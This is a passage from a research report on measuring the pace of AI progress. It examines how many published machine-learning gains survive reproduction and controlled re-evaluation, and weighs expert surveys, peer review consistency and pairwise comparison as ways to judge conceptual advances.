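Yan and Ni suggest that AI may help researchers combine sources close to their own specialty in new ways, but a change in how people choose references could produce the same result. In the earlier example, 60 later papers cite only the focal paper and 20 also cite its references, so the score without n_k is 0.50. If a writing assistant had left out a few background references, and 10 of those 20 papers cited none of the focal paper's other references, the score would be (70 − 10)/80, or 0.75, even though the paper's idea was the same.

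Yan and Ni didn't adjust for the length of reference lists because they argued that this would remove part of what the index measures. That is reasonable for describing citation patterns, but it means that shorter lists could still explain the result. Reference lists at NeurIPS did get shorter, from about 61 entries on average in 2022 to 55 in 2024, although Rangarajan and Krishnan say the cause is unknown. A change of topic could also explain the result. A medical researcher who started writing about chatbots in 2023 may have used one to help draft the paper, and would have had few established papers to cite.

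If thousands of authors let the same few models rewrite their abstracts, the abstracts would probably become more alike, and text-based novelty scores could fall as the distances between abstracts shrink. The same change in writing habits could then make research look more disruptive by its citations and less novel by its wording.

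## How many published gains survive independent testing

A typical machine learning paper claims a gain, meaning that a new method scores higher than an older one. Outsiders can test this claim in two ways. In a reproduction, they try to obtain the number the paper reports. In a controlled re-evaluation, they run the new method and the baseline with the same tuning, data and computing budget to see whether the gain remains. A paper can easily pass one test and fail the other.

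Suppose a paper reports 82% accuracy for its new method and 78% for the baseline, a gain of 4 points. Another team runs the authors' code and also gets 82%, so the reproduction succeeds. The team then tunes the baseline as carefully as the authors tuned their own method, and the baseline rises to 81.2%. The share of the gain that disappears is:

(tuned baseline − reported baseline) / (new method − reported baseline) = (81.2 − 78) / (82 − 78) = 0.8

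Only 0.8 points of the gain remain, and that could be noise if scores vary by a point from one training run to the next.

This can happen without dishonesty, because authors know their own method best and may copy the baseline's score from an earlier paper. But it can greatly inflate a measured rate of progress. If five papers each report 82% against the same untuned 78%, their published gains add up to 20 points, although the best available score has only risen from 81.2% to 82%.

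### Obtaining the reported number

The best-known reproduction rate in machine learning comes from Raff (2019), *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, which describes one person's attempts over six years to implement published methods without looking at the authors' code. Raff succeeded with 162 of 255 papers, or 63.5%. Success usually meant confirming at least 75% of a paper's claims, with some leeway. For example, a 300-fold speedup was enough to confirm a claimed 700-fold speedup. The criteria didn't require Raff to tune the older methods any harder than the authors had, so a gain over a weak baseline could pass.

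AI agents can now attempt this work in bulk. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave four agents 100 papers from the NeurIPS 2025 conference. For each paper, the researchers chose one target number in advance, such as 79.42% accuracy on a set of satellite images, and set a tolerance and a limit on computing time. Each target came from the reported experiment that needed the least computation while still supporting the main claim. Success rates depended heavily on what each paper's authors had released.

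| What the authors released | What the agent had to do | Papers | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | Run the experiment | 34 | 41% |
| Code and data | Train the model, then test it | 33 | 27% |
| No code, but public data | Write the code from the paper | 33 | 15% |

The three groups are about the same size by design, but papers without code are less common at the conference. The strongest agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, has an overall rate of about 30% when we weight its results by each group's share of the conference's papers.

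The other 70% of papers may still be correct. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reproduced 27 of the 100 papers, and the weakest agent, MiniMax-M2.7, reproduced 10. At least 17 of MiniMax-M2.7's failures were therefore on papers that another agent reproduced. The most common mistake, in 63 of the 400 runs, was to write the method from scratch without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. In another 46 runs, the agent ran the wrong experiment. Failed attempts used only 29% of their computing budget on average, so most agents gave up or finished early.

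In 76 runs, an agent followed the method faithfully and still missed the target, which is more suspicious. But no human tried to reproduce the same results on the same machines, so Salunkhe and colleagues can't separate the agents' errors from random variation or errors in the papers. They also left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, and stronger agents would probably have reproduced more results.

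### The ICML 2026 challenge

In July 2026, the companies Hugging Face and AlphaXiv set out to reproduce the major claims of every paper at the ICML conference, according to *Reproducing ICML 2026*, their instructions for participating agents. Hugging Face's public announcement, also titled *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026), offered $20 of computing credit to each of the first 750 people who signed up and requested it.

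*What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (Abid) describes a 19-day effort in which 1,221 participants used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers and an automated judge checked their records. At least one claim held up in 51% of the papers, but participants fully reproduced only 266, or 12%. The gap is large because the average paper had about 16 claims. For 23% of the papers, someone disputed at least one claim or reported it as false.

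That 23% isn't an error rate either. In 242 cases, independent teams reached conflicting results about the same paper. Salunkhe and colleagues report that the organizers re-verified every claimed falsification, and some turned out to be mistaken. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes one that the organizers withdrew because the reproduction had compared running times in different units. Other problems were real, including a flawed theorem about robustness, a program that optimized a different quantity from the one in the paper's theory, and scores distorted by padding, the filler that makes texts equal in length. Many of the remaining cases were inconclusive because the authors hadn't released something essential or because the participants could only run a small test.

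Dong and colleagues ran their own audit at a smaller conference, STAI-X 2026, where they could ask the authors about each failure. An agent checked 133 tables and figures from 36 papers, and 85 of the checks were unsuccessful. In 68 of those 85 cases, the agent judged that the authors didn't need to do anything, for example because they had already explained that the data were private or that the full experiment took too long to run. Human reviewers raised 20 issues in all and closed every one after the authors clarified or repaired their materials, though some results remained unverified. So 64% of the checks were unsuccessful, but only 15% of the results needed a response from the authors. The audit was designed to decide what to ask of authors rather than whether each result was true, but the gap shows that a raw failure rate means little without the reasons for the failures.

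The harshest figures of 2026 come from SAI, a company co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago. SAI used agents to audit all 168 papers that ICML had selected for talks, out of 23,918 submissions. According to 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), a Chinese press report, SAI completed 105 reproductions. It confirmed more than 40% of the claims in 34 papers, and more than 80% in 8 of those. A second press report, 程's *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (2026), gives the same counts out of 92 papers with at least five checkable claims. Either way, fewer than one in ten of these highly rated papers passed the 80% mark.

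程 describes the 58 papers below the 40% mark as impossible to reproduce, but a paper could fall in that group just because of a missing file or an outdated software library. Four papers relied on models that had since gone offline. A few discrepancies were more damaging. One paper claimed its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the released version had trained 6.31%. The median cost of a full reproduction was about $8,900, and 17 papers cost more than $100,000 each to reproduce.

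### Weak baselines

Published gains have often shrunk or disappeared when researchers re-tested them under controlled conditions. In 2019, Maurizio Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues examined 18 neural methods for recommending products or films. They could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort, and simple older methods could often beat six of those seven. In 2020, Kevin Musgrave and colleagues looked at metric learning, which trains a network to place similar images close together. Papers had claimed to more than double the accuracy of older methods, but when Musgrave's team compared the methods under equal conditions, the improvements over time were marginal.

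In 2021, Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google tested dozens of proposed modifications to the Transformer in a single codebase, and most didn't meaningfully improve performance. The ones that helped were mostly minor changes or had been developed in that same codebase, which suggests that some gains depend on undocumented details of the software. But a few of the useful modifications, such as gated activation functions and layers that use only part of the network for each input, later became common in large models.

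Optimizers are a more recent example that bears directly on forecasts. Most developers long relied on AdamW, while many papers proposed replacements said to train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), by Kaiyue Wen and colleagues at Stanford, compared ten optimizers, each tuned separately, on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters.

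The AdamW baseline in many earlier papers was badly tuned. For a model with about 0.1 billion parameters, changing only the learning rate (how far the parameters move at each step) could make AdamW about twice as fast as it was with a widely copied recipe, a gain as large as the biggest claimed for any of its replacements. Copying one optimizer's settings to another was also unfair, because their best settings differed. Comparing optimizers partway through training could mislead too, because their ranking sometimes changed before the end.

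Some of the published speedup survived independent testing. The fastest optimizers, including Muon and SOAP, adjust parameters using whole matrices instead of treating each parameter separately. They were about 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW at 0.1 billion parameters, a compute saving of 29%, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion, a saving of 9%. A forecaster who applied the published speedup of up to 2 times to a large model would have expected a saving of 50%.

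The Transformer showed the opposite pattern, with its lead over the LSTM growing with scale. But 1.2 billion parameters is small by current standards, and the trend may not continue in larger models. In 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI thought the idea was worth using in a much larger model, and trained its trillion-parameter Kimi K2 with a version of Muon.

### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

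After OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 showed that reinforcement learning could make language models much better at mathematics, researchers published many variations on the technique. In each, a program rewards the model for correct answers. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) retested a group of these models under the same conditions.

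They first found that the benchmarks were too noisy to support the claims. One popular benchmark, AIME 2024, is a school mathematics competition with only 30 problems, so one extra correct answer raises the score by 3.3 percentage points. Language models also choose their words partly at random, and repeating the same test with different random seeds produced standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across the small models they tested. Changing the hardware could move a score by as much as 8 points. Many papers had reported gains smaller than these variations.

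Hochlehnert and colleagues therefore averaged ten runs on each of the smaller benchmarks and chose the best settings for each model. The table shows four of the models they tested, and each entry gives the score before and after further training. AIME 2025 is a newer set of problems, and MATH-500 is a set of 500 easier ones.

| Model and type of training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
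| Open-RS3: reinforcement learning on a model already trained on R1's answers | 28.7 → 29.7 | 22.3 → 24.7 | 84.9 → 84.2 |
| DeepScaleR: reinforcement learning on the same model | 28.7 → 37.0 | 22.3 → 30.3 | 84.9 → 87.8 |
| Oat-Zero: reinforcement learning on a base model for mathematics | 20.7 → 28.0 | 8.7 → 8.8 | 64.3 → 79.4 |
| OpenThinker: supervised training on a larger model's worked solutions | 12.3 → 30.5 | 7.3 → 26.0 | 77.1 → 88.3 |

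The Open-RS paper reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement. Most other variants that started from the same model also failed to produce a meaningful gain, with the exception of DeepScaleR. Reinforcement learning worked better on base models, which haven't yet had this kind of training, but even there the gains on AIME 2024 often failed to carry over to AIME 2025, which suggests the methods had adapted to one particular test. Gains from supervised training on worked solutions held up well.

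Reinforcement learning for reasoning was still a real advance, despite these results. The disappointing variants started from the R1-Distill models, which had learned from the answers of R1, a model DeepSeek had itself trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. The original idea had therefore already improved the baseline, and most of the small changes that followed added little. A count of papers in early 2025 would have recorded many new advances when there had been one large advance and many variations on it.

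Some of the most widely discussed papers also understated their baselines. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models, several of which reported gains from random rewards or no external reward. In most of them, the starting model's score was well below the score that its developers or independent testers had published. Better prompts and a more reliable way of reading the model's answers could recover much of the supposed gain without training.

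One of the seven, *Spurious Rewards*, reported that random rewards raised a model's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points from a baseline of about 49%, which implies a final score of about 70%. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the same starting model at 64.3%. With that baseline, the gain is only about 6 points, roughly three-tenths of the reported gain.

However, Chandak and colleagues compared published scores and didn't retest the trained models. A better test might have raised the trained models' scores too, preserving more of the gain. Their evidence shows that the papers hadn't established their claims, but not that the methods don't work.

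Equal tuning doesn't help if the benchmark no longer distinguishes good methods from bad ones. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues trained models with reinforcement learning on a benchmark's practice questions and, separately, on its test questions. Training on test questions is normally cheating and should give a large advantage, but the two approaches scored almost the same. The practice questions are probably so similar to the test that a high score is little evidence that a model can solve anything else.

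### Graph learning and scientific applications

Graph learning makes predictions about networks, such as the atoms in a molecule or the links between web pages. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) used a language model to extract 27,723 results from 885 peer-reviewed papers, enough to measure weak baselines across most of the field. In 67.1% of the papers, at least one method scored significantly lower than it had in an earlier paper on the same dataset.

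Many of the gaps were large. Ritzert calculated how much closer each method would come to the record if its best published score replaced the reported one. This is the calculation from the start of this section, with the record in place of the new method. In 38.5% of cases, the correction closed at least half the distance to the record.

The 67.1% figure probably overstates the problem, though. It counts any paper with at least one weak result, and the papers average about 31 results each. If a paper reports 20 sound baseline scores, and each has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly too low by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.975^20, or about 40%. Ritzert didn't correct for this. The best published score for a method is also likely to be a lucky one, and some papers may have used slightly different test conditions. Counting individual results instead of papers gives much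 lower rates, reaching 29.6% on the worst dataset.

A weak baseline also matters only if the paper's main claim depends on it. Ritzert's comparison with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) is better evidence on this point. An MLP is a simple network that, in these tests, ignores the links in the graph. In 57.3% of the papers that used the Cornell dataset, the best published MLP beat every graph-based method in the paper, so a higher Cornell score in those papers is no evidence of progress in using graphs. Weak baselines were less common on a set of benchmarks with a public, manually updated leaderboard, probably because authors could easily look up the best known scores.

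*Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (Ellington, Wang et al., 2026) used an AI system to build new baselines instead of searching for better published ones. It covered 36 scientific prediction tasks for which papers in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals had proposed deep learning methods. Claude Opus 5 wrote a program for each task. The programs couldn't use pretrained models or graphics processors, and each could run for at most 30 minutes.

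They measured how much of the published method's advantage the new baseline recovered, compared with a trivial rule such as always predicting the most common answer:

baseline strength = (new baseline − trivial rule) / (published method − trivial rule)

If the trivial rule scores 50%, the published method 90% and the new baseline 88%, the baseline gains 38 points over the trivial rule and the published method gains 40, so the baseline's strength is 38/40, or 95%. The median strength across the 36 tasks was 95.5%. On 12 of them, the new baseline matched or beat the published method.

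A strength of 95% can still leave a useful difference between the two methods. If the published method scores 99% and the new baseline 96.5%, the strength is again about 95%, but the baseline makes three and a half times as many errors. "Simple" is also a loose term, because 47 of the 157 programs that produced a score used PyTorch, a library for building neural networks. At most, the results show that the predictions in the 12 papers didn't need the specialized method. The papers may still contain a new idea or a valuable dataset. They also apply deep learning to fields such as biology, so the result may not carry over to papers at machine learning conferences.

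### Which papers get tested

These studies don't support a single discount for the whole field, because people tend to re-evaluate areas they already distrust. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Nick McGreivy and Ammar Hakim of 76 papers that claimed machine learning could solve certain physics equations faster than standard numerical methods. Sixty of the papers, or 79%, had understated how well the standard methods perform. Because this area wasn't picked at random, that rate may not hold for the rest of the field.

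Suppose a fifth of research areas have serious problems and 80% of their gains are false, compared with 20% in the other areas. If all areas are the same size, the overall rate is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 20%, or 32%. Researchers who tested only the bad areas would report 80%. Publication adds to this bias, since showing that a famous method fails makes a better paper than showing that it works as described. NeurIPS may reduce this problem. According to *MLRC 2026* (2026), its reproducibility challenge is now an official part of the conference and welcomes studies that confirm earlier results as well as those that don't.

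Practical limits bias the sample in other ways. Ellington and colleagues could only use studies with public data, and researchers who share their data may be more careful than average. RECLAIM excludes experiments that need more than 96 hours on a high-end processor or depend on a paid model. None of these projects can test methods that companies keep secret.

Iversen, Nasri and colleagues used a random sample to study a narrower question in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*. They checked whether 100 randomly chosen papers had released the code behind their results. Some code was available for 87% of the papers, but the auditing agent found code for all of a paper's traced results in only 8% of cases. It also flagged 609 discrepancies between papers and code. Eleven researchers reviewed 120 of these and judged only 1.7% to be incorrect,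 so the tool seems fairly reliable. But a gain can be real even if the released code is incomplete. A forecaster would need a study that retuned the baselines for a random sample of machine learning papers, and none of these studies did that.

Even a reliable average would give too little weight to the most important methods. Thousands of teams have used the Transformer, and each successful use is an informal test. Most methods in a re-evaluation are never used that widely. If a few widely used methods account for most of the field's progress, a high rate of false gains among the rest would waste a lot of effort without changing the pace much.

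### Changes over time

False gains distort a measured growth rate only if their share changes. If papers report 1,000 gains one year and 2,000 the next, and half survive testing in both years, the number of real gains still doubles. If the surviving share falls from 50% to 25%, the number of real gains stays at 500.

There is little evidence on how many published gains survive independent testing. Raff found no significant link between publication year and reproducibility in papers from 1984 to 2017, though most of them dated from 2000 or later. The share of AI papers that came with both code and data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. This should raise reproduction rates, even if the gains are no more genuine than before.

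Other evidence suggests that mistakes have increased. A checking program based on GPT-5 found an average of 3.8 objective errors per paper in NeurIPS papers from 2021 and 5.9 in those from 2025. More than half of all the errors it found were in mathematics and formulas, and many wouldn't affect a performance claim. The increase could also partly reflect longer papers. Neither trend shows whether the share of gains that survive a controlled re-evaluation has gone up or down.

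### Real gains and new ideas

If anyone could look up whether a published gain was real, we could remove many hype-driven claims from a count of advances, but we still wouldn't know which of the remaining advances were conceptual. In the table below, a gain counts as surviving if others can reproduce it and it remains when compared with a well-tuned baseline.

| | Gain survives | Gain doesn't survive |
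|---|---|---|
| **New idea** | The Transformer, which kept its advantage at larger scales | The Wasserstein GAN, whose idea stayed in use even though its claimed advantage didn't hold up |
| **No new idea** | OpenThinker, which applied a known kind of supervised training to worked solutions and made large, repeatable gains | Open-RS, which applied a known kind of reinforcement learning to a small model and made no significant gain when retested |

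Counting only the gains that survive would exclude the Wasserstein GAN along with Open-RS, and would leave OpenThinker in the same group as the Transformer. Suppose 10 of 100 published gains contain a new idea, and 40 gains survive testing, including 6 of those 10. New ideas then make up 15% of the surviving group instead of 10%, but the group is still mostly incremental work, and the count misses the other 4 new ideas.

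Cheaper testing won't solve this, because rerunning an experiment doesn't reveal whether its idea was new. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which 936 AI agents spent twelve weeks writing studies and reviewing each other's work. The agents checked results reliably when they ran the code, but they produced few new ideas. If that pattern holds, the number of verified results could grow much faster than the number of new ideas, and counting surviving gains would overstate the rate of conceptual progress.

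## What expert surveys, peer review and lists of insights can tell

Someone has to judge whether the idea behind a verified gain was new and how much it mattered. AI researchers are the obvious people to ask, because they remember what people in the field believed before the idea appeared. They have given their judgements in surveys, peer reviews and lists of the insights they consider most important.

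### Surveys about past progress

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed authors from leading machine learning conferences in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Most questions were about the future, but a few were about the past. In one of these, quoted in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), respondents named the AI area they had worked in longest, divided their time in it into two halves, and answered the question "In which half was the rate of progress in your area higher?" They could also answer that the two were about the same. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers from all three surveys.

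| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Faster in second half | Faster in first half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 67% | 10% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 56% | 18% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 60% | 17% |

Grace and colleagues take this as a sign that AI progress accelerated over the respondents' careers, but those careers were short. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) gives a median of six years for 2016, and the median time in the area was five years in 2023. A typical respondent in 2023 was therefore comparing the last two and a half years with the two and a half before that. The answers also give only the direction of change, so a 5% increase counts the same as a tenfold one.

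People remember recent advances more easily than older ones, and someone in their first year in a field may not recognize an advance. Both effects would lead most respondents to choose the second half even if the rate had never changed. A survey of a field that nobody thinks is speeding up would show how large this bias is. Without one, the drop from 67% to 56% between 2016 and 2022 may be more informative than either number, because a constant bias would affect both surveys alike. The drop suggests that a smaller share of researchers had experienced an acceleration in the years before 2022 than in the early years of the deep learning boom, though the mix of people and topics at the conferences had also changed.

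The choice of whom to ask also biases survey results. AI Impacts contacted people who had recently published at leading conferences, and researchers tend to move into areas that are doing well and leave those that have stalled. Suppose there are ten areas with 100 authors each, and progress speeds up in five areas and slows down in the other five. If the faster areas grow to 400 authors each and the others stay the same size, 80% of authors will work in an area that sped up, although half the areas slowed down.

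Low response rates are probably a smaller problem. For the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues compared respondents with a random sample of people who hadn't responded and found only small differences in seniority and citations. However, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), authors with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average person contacted. Many of them would have known the field for longer than the typical respondent.

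### Half as many insights

AI Impacts also asked respondents how much less AI capabilities would have progressed over the past decade with half as much of one input. For algorithms, the instructions included the sentence "You might imagine this as conceptual insights being half as frequent." This is probably the closest a large survey has come to asking about conceptual progress. For hardware, respondents were asked to imagine that the cost of computing had fallen by a factor of 5 instead of 20, which is about half as far on a logarithmic scale. The table combines the 2016 medians with those from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022).

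| Input | Median loss of progress, 2016 | Median loss of progress, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Half as much researcher effort | 30% | 25% |
| Half the fall in computing costs | 50% | 60% |
| Half as much work on training data | 40% | 50% |
| Half as much funding | 40% | 35% |
| Half as much progress in algorithms | 50% | 50% |

If AI progress were a simple sum of contributions from computing, algorithms and data, a 50% loss from halving algorithmic progress would mean that algorithms were responsible for all of it, not half. The losses from halving each input would always add up to 50%. For example, if computing contributed 40% of progress, algorithms 40% and data 20%, halving them would reduce progress by 20%, 20% and 10%. The 2022 medians for these inputs add up to 160%, so they don't fit a simple sum.

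Respondents may have thought of the inputs as complements, so that new algorithms achieve little without more computing power. In the extreme case, where the scarcest input determines the rate of progress, halving any one input could halve progress. But some respondents may simply have reasoned that half the input gives half the output. In 2023, far more respondents than expected answered 0% or 100%. In an earlier version of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) interpret this as a possible sign that people misunderstood the question.

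The ranking of the inputs also changed. In 2016, algorithms tied with computing costs for first place, though only 59 people answered the question about algorithms and 64 the one about computing. In 2023, respondents still ranked cheaper computing first, but ranked algorithms last, along with researcher effort. The two surveys covered different decades, which overlapped by three years. Respondents in 2023 may have judged the whole decade largely by its last year or two, when the most impressive systems were very large models.

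### How far the field has come

Robin Hanson, an economist, tried to avoid asking for a forecast. From 2012 he asked AI researchers he met how far their own subfield had come in the past 20 years, as a share of the distance to human-level ability. If progress continues at the same speed, the remaining time is:

years remaining = years so far × (1 − share covered) / share covered

AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014), last extended in 2017, lists researchers' estimates of how much of the distance to human-level ability their subfield had covered in the previous 20 years. Most of the answers were 10% or lower. At a constant pace, an answer of 10% implies another 180 years, and 5% implies another 380. Of the nine entries that mention a change of pace, four reported acceleration, three reported almost none, and two reported a slowdown.

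Experts' estimates of progress toward human-level performance varied greatly. Boi Faltings thought computers had passed human level 20 years earlier in constraint satisfaction, which means finding solutions that obey a set of rules. Francesca Rossi, asked about constraint reasoning, said the field had covered 10% of the distance. Extrapolating from such estimates also worked poorly. In 2016, Henry Kautz estimated that language research had come 10% of the way in 20 years, which implied another 180 years of work, but the Transformer appeared the following year.

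AI Impacts asked its respondents a similar question but used the time each person had spent in the area. In 2023, the median projection was only 19 years. Progress was probably faster in this later period, but the shorter time frame could also account for much of the difference. At a pace of 10% in 20 years, someone who has worked in an area for two years should answer 1%, which projects to about 200 years. If that person rounds up to 5%, the projection falls to 38 years.

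Wording can change answers just as much when researchers predict dates directly. In 2023, half the respondents gave the year by which an event would reach a given probability, and the other half gave the probability that it would happen by a given year. The median time until machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 17 years with one wording and 34 with the other. Asking about all occupations instead of all tasks changed the combined forecast from 2047 to 2116. There is little reason to expect judgements about the past to be less sensitive to wording.

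### The expert panels of 2025 and 2026

A panel that answers the same question repeatedly can at least show when its members change their minds. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes LEAP, a monthly survey of computer scientists, economists and other experts, members of the public, and superforecasters, who are people with an unusually good record in forecasting contests. In 2026, the organizers repeated a question from the first survey, held in the summer of 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

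One LEAP question describes slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI compresses years of research into days or weeks and outperforms any human software engineer. The institute originally reported that experts gave this scenario a 23% chance. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a forum post, objected to the question's framing and the institute's presentation of the answers. Panellists had actually estimated what share of the panel would say in 2030 that events most resembled each scenario. An expert who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" gives the same answer as one who sees a 23% chance that everyone will. The institute later corrected its description.

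LEAP's questions are mostly about the future, so it measures the pace of progress only indirectly, through how far experts' expectations differ from what happens. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the problems on a hard programming benchmark in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The benchmark had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 reached the level expected for 2030 by solving five. Other models had already solved three problems between them, though none had solved more than one.

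The institute found in an earlier study that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other benchmarks. But in a separate survey about 2025, the combined forecasts were about right on benchmarks and too low on AI companies' revenue, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Even when experts are surprised, the cause could be new ideas, more computing power or an underestimate of the starting point.

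A more precise survey question would help. In a pilot study on how AI might speed up AI research, METR (2025) measured progress between two models in effective compute, allowing a team about three months to adapt the older algorithms to the larger scale. Experts who answer in these terms at least use the same unit, although effective compute doesn't separate new ideas from other sources of progress.

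### How well people judge their own speedup

AI companies often ask their own staff whether AI is accelerating their research. METR tested this kind of judgement in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The developers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced their time by 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI. METR (2026), reporting on a later survey of AI use, puts the average error at about 40 percentage points.

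The developers' 40-point error can't simply be subtracted from other people's estimates. They thought their tasks took 0.80 times as long with AI, but the true figure was 1.19, so they were wrong by a factor of about 1.5. If someone who reports working twice as fast is wrong by the same factor, the real speedup is about 1.3. But there is no evidence that the error is the same for different people, tools or kinds of work. METR notes that surveys have tended to show larger productivity gains than field experiments, but that the size of the overestimate is hard to determine. It also suspects that its own employees' answers were affected by knowing about past gaps between perceived and real gains.

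The slowdown is out of date. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that newer models probably do speed developers up substantially, but that the same kind of experiment can no longer measure the effect reliably. Some developers refused to take part, or withheld tasks, because they expected AI to help and didn't want to work without it. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would cut the time for five of them by 60% and for the other five by 10%, an average saving of 35%. If the developer withholds three of the first five, the measured saving falls to about 24%. Many developers now also run several AI agents at once, which makes the time spent on any one task harder to interpret. Surveys are therefore likely to overstate the speedup, and this kind of experiment to understate it.

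In May 2026, METR criticized how Anthropic had used a staff survey in a report on the risks of automated research. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and cited its own evidence that people answer such questions inaccurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's model automating research was very low, but it based this judgment on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

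Small samples give imprecise estimates even when everyone agrees. If all 16 people in a random sample answer "no", up to 17% of the whole staff could still answer "yes" (with 95% confidence). Coarse answers are a bigger problem for measuring a rate. If the only question is whether AI can replace a researcher, everyone might answer "no" two years in a row even if their research went from 1.2 to 3 times its former pace in between.

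A perfectly accurate estimate of speedup wouldn't measure conceptual progress either. A developer who writes code twice as fast may run more experiments without having any more ideas, and may still have to wait for computing power to run them.

### What peer reviewers can recognize

Peer reviewers judge specific papers, and conferences keep their scores, so a forecaster could in principle use reviews to count important ideas. NeurIPS organizers have twice tested how consistent these judgements are. Huang reports that in 2014, two independent committees reviewed the same 166 submissions and made different decisions on 25.9% of them.

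The two committees' rate of disagreement sounds better than it is, because both rejected most papers. Each aimed to accept about 22.5%, and two committees accepting that share at random would disagree on 2 × 0.225 × 0.775, or about 35%, of the papers. The real committees' rate was only about a quarter lower than that. Either committee would have rejected more than half of the papers the other accepted. When the organizers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 submissions, the committees disagreed on 23%, only a little less than before.

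Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, later compared the papers' review scores with their citations. Scores had no correlation with citations among accepted papers, but higher scores went with more citations among rejected ones. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. This fits the later finding that ICLR review scores are almost unrelated to disruption, and it seriously limits the use of review scores for counting the rare papers that change a field.

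Averaging review scores can reduce random disagreement, but the average doesn't measure the rate of progress, because reviewers compare a paper with what the field already knows and with the other submissions that year. If every paper became twice as important, the average score might not change. ICLR accepted between 26% and 33% of submissions every year from 2017 to 2025, so the number of accepted papers mostly followed the number submitted. Reviewers also have to judge a paper before anyone has built on it.

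### Comparing discoveries in pairs

People who judge past discoveries can take later work into account. In a 2018 essay in The Atlantic, Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen described a survey in which scientists compared pairs of Nobel Prize-winning discoveries. A physicist might judge whether discovering the neutron contributed more to scientific understanding than discovering the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang. For physics, 93 researchers from leading departments judged 1,370 pairs. A decade's score was the probability that judges would rate a discovery from that decade above one from another decade.

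Physics had its best scores from the 1910s through the 1930s and did worse afterwards. Chemistry and medicine improved slightly in the second half of the century. Because the number of prizes had stayed roughly constant while the number of scientists and their funding had grown enormously, Collison and Nielsen concluded that each important discovery now takes much more effort. They stopped at the end of the 1980s because the Nobel committees had recognized few later discoveries.

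Such comparisons are easier than rating importance on a scale from 1 to 10, because the judges don't have to agree on what a 7 means. Language models also differ in how they use a scale. Huang had five of them rate the same 2,000 papers for disruptive potential, and they agreed more on the order of the papers than on the scores. Their rankings had an average correlation of 0.60, but a measure of how closely their scores agreed averaged only 0.28.

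A similar study of AI could begin with 50 influential papers from each of the last five decades, chosen by the same rule. Judges would see two at a time and decide which one did more to change how researchers understand or build learning systems. If each of the 250 papers appeared in 20 comparisons, the study would need 2,500 judgements, or 25 from each of 100 researchers. A standard statistical model, known as Bradley–Terry, would then give each paper a strength s that best explains the results:

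probability that paper i beats paper j = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

A paper with a strength of 3 should beat one with a strength of 1 in three out of four comparisons.

To measure a rate, researchers could choose a familiar idea as a threshold and count how many ideas from each decade are stronger. One possible threshold is dropout, which makes a network more reliable by randomly switching off parts of it during training. Counting would be better than averaging the strength of each decade's papers, which wouldn't give a rate because every decade would contribute 50 papers however many good ideas it had. The original lists would have to be long enough to include every serious candidate, and several papers about one idea would have to count as a single entry.

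Hindsight would still favour older work. Almost all of deep learning relies on backpropagation, so judges might prefer it to the Transformer because it came first. Asking only about an idea's influence in its first ten years would make the comparison fairer, but would exclude ideas from the most recent decade, which forecasters care about most. Researchers also know the advances made during their own careers best, so the organizers would need judges of different ages. They should also give some judges the same pair twice to check their consistency.

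### Counting insights

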